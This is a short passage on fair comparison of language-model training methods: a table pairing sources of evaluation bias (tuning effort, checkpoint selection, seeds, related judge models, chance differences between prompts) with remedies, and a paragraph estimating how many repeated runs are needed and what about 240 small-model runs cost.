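| Tuning effort | Give each method the same number of trials, on the model and data used in the final comparison, and extend any range whose best value lies at the edge |
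| Choice of checkpoint | Choose on separate prompts, never by the benchmark score that will be reported |
| Random seed | Repeat the whole loop with several seeds, and check that they change the order of the data |
| Kinship between labeller and judge | Use a judge from an unrelated family, and a second judge as a check |
| Scores from different evaluations | Generate and judge every model's responses again under the same conditions |
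| Chance differences between prompts | Report paired differences with standard errors, and correct for the number of methods tested |

Repeated runs are the largest expense. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, each method needs about eight runs to give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points, even with unlimited prompts. Small models make this affordable. Li's roughly 240 runs took about 235 GPU-hours, including evaluation, and cost about $700. But the rankings from small models may not hold for larger ones, so the most promising methods would still need several runs at the size people intend to use.
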